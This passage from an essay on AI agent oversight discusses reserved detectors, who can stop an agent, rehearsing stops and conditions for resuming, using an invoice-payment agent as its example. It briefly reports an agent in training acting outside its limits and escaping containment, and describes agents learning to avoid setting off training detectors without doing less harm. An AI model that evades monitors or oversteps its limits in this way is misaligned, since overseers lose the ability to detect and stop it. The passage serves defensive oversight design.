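The main objection to keeping trigger signals out of training is that developers lose some of their best training examples, since triggers often catch the mistakes they most want to correct. OpenAI reports that improving a model's results on evaluations derived from real incidents led to safer behaviour in production. This is a good reason to train on incidents that people have investigated, but not to reward an agent just because it didn't set off a trigger. The distinction isn't perfect, since developers often learn of incidents through the same triggers.

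As a compromise, developers can reserve a detector that they never use for training or for choosing between versions of the agent. Suppose alarms from the other detectors fall by 80% after training, but those from the reserved detector fall by only 10%. The agent may have learned to avoid setting off the detectors used in training without doing less harm. Developers would need to investigate, because the results could also differ if the detectors look for different problems. The reserved detector becomes less independent each time developers change the training in response to its results.

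### Name who may stop the agent

An agent may depend on several organisations, each able to stop only part of its activity. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that the party with technical control over a stop may be neither the technology's developer nor its owner, and they advise finding out who has that control and how to reach them. This may be difficult for a large model. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that such models run across data centres built to avoid single points of failure, and that a company may not control all the ones its model uses.

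The problem grows when agents from different organisations interact. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three situations. If one organisation governs every agent, it can act on the whole system alone. If several organisations share a set of rules, none of them can act on the whole system alone. Open environments, such as the public internet, have no central authority.

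If the invoice agent negotiates with suppliers' agents in a shared marketplace, the firm can stop its own agent but can't stop the others from exchanging messages. The marketplace's rules should therefore state who can suspend the other agents' accounts and how quickly that party must respond.

Even within the firm, naming one person isn't enough, because a finance manager who works 40 hours a week is away about 76% of the time, while the agent may run continuously. The firm can name deputies, but if several people receive the same alert, each may assume someone else will deal with it. Assigning one person to each shift would reduce this risk while still allowing others to act. The firm would have to pay for night cover or let the harness pause the agent automatically until morning.

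### Rehearse the stop

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training began acting outside its limits. According to Stan, an alert fired about 12 minutes later, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes after that. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives compatible times, though both accounts rely on the company's own report.

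Detection took about 12 of the roughly 162 minutes, or 7%, so even a perfect detector would have saved only those 12. A working automatic stop could have saved most of the remaining 150 or so. A firm that measures only how quickly its monitor raises an alert could therefore overlook the main cause of delay.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, warns that setting up automatic alerts does not turn on automatic stopping. The two are easy to confuse when setting up a system.

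Regular tests limit how long a fault can remain hidden. If faults occur at an average rate of λ, and the firm tests the stop at intervals of T and repairs it immediately, a fault will on average arise about halfway between two tests. The stop is then out of order for a share of the time equal to roughly

**λT/2**,

provided that faults are rare compared with tests. If a fault occurs once every two years on average, quarterly tests leave the stop broken about 6% of the time and monthly tests about 2%.

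Reminding people what to do may also help them respond faster. After the fatal escalator accident in Somerville, the transit authority ran a campaign urging riders to use the stop buttons. Perez reports that when the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, someone stopped it within about two minutes, compared with more than twenty the first time. This is a single case, and publicity about the death may have mattered as much as the campaign.

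Every live test interrupts work. For the invoice firm, a monthly test might cost $50, which is small compared with a $20,000 fraud. But stopping a process plant for a test can be dangerous, so its operators may have to test parts of the system separately. Tests on a quiet afternoon may also miss problems that occur on payday.

A useful rehearsal has to cover every step from the alert to the point where the agent can no longer act. For the invoice agent, it should end with the bank refusing a test payment, because Joshi found that a "stopped" entry in the harness's log can be false. According to Stan, California's governor told state officials in September to check regularly that any AI kill switch works. Those checks will be of little use if they confirm only that the switch sends a signal.

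### Fix the conditions for resuming

A suspended agent doesn't set off alarms, so a lack of alarms during the suspension is not evidence that the agent is safe to restart. Someone has to decide what evidence would be enough, preferably before there is pressure to restart it.

The suspension of Anthropic's two models in June 2026 illustrates the difficulty. The government cited a way to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and argued that other public models had comparable abilities. According to a news report cited by Perez, the company had 90 minutes to take down the publicly released model. Access returned in stages, ending with worldwide release on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass.

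According to Perez, current provisions on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this kind of staged return, conditional on evidence. It had the merit of tying the condition for resuming to the reason for the stop, but the condition fits neither side's argument very well. If the bypass was as narrow as Anthropic said, withdrawing both models was probably excessive. If it showed that the safeguards were generally weak, blocking that one method was not enough to make the models safe. The two sides needed to agree on what the bypass showed about the safeguards, as well as on whether it worked.

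Before restarting its agent after a confirmed fraud, the invoice firm could require an explanation of how the forgery got through, a ledger that matches the bank's records, and approval from someone who doesn't benefit from quick payments. It could then restore the agent's permissions gradually, starting with suppliers it has already verified.

These conditions should not apply to every alarm. If the investigation raised the cost of a false stop from $50 to $500, the threshold would rise from 0.25% to about 2.4%. The firm's detector, whose alarms are right 0.94% of the time, would then no longer be worth acting on. The effort required to resume should therefore depend on what the first inquiry finds.

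OpenAI describes a much lighter procedure for one of its models. A monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm is false. False alarms therefore cause little disruption, but the decision is left to someone who wants the work finished. The invoice firm could let a clerk release a payment after phoning the supplier, and apply the stricter conditions only if the supplier denies sending the invoice.

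### Review thresholds on a schedule

A scheduled review can catch drift, and it makes the firm look for missed stops as well as false ones. The Singapore consensus has a separate principle on drift, which calls for continuously monitoring whether an agent still behaves as it did when it was approved. That monitoring should not rely on the agent's own reports.

A review needs enough test cases to detect a change. If the firm's detector still misses 5% of frauds, it should miss about three of sixty planted forgeries. Ten misses would be strong evidence that the detector had worsened, but five could easily be chance. Small tests can therefore reveal only large changes, but preparing even sixty realistic forgeries every quarter takes considerable work.

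Frequent reviews also create more opportunities to loosen the trigger. The firm can guard against this by requiring anyone who proposes a higher threshold to show that a false stop now does more harm, that a missed stop now does less harm, or that the risk estimates were too high. Many complaints about interruptions would not be enough unless they were evidence of one of these.

The firm should review the trigger whenever it changes the agent's model, tools or type of work, as well as every quarter. If it replaces the model the day after a quarterly review and waits for the next one, it could rely on outdated error rates for nearly three months. It should also keep a lower spending limit in place until it has tested the new arrangement. A firm that updates its agent every week may find this impractical. It could instead run a short test after each update and use the full set of forgeries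 only for changes that affect how the agent makes payments.
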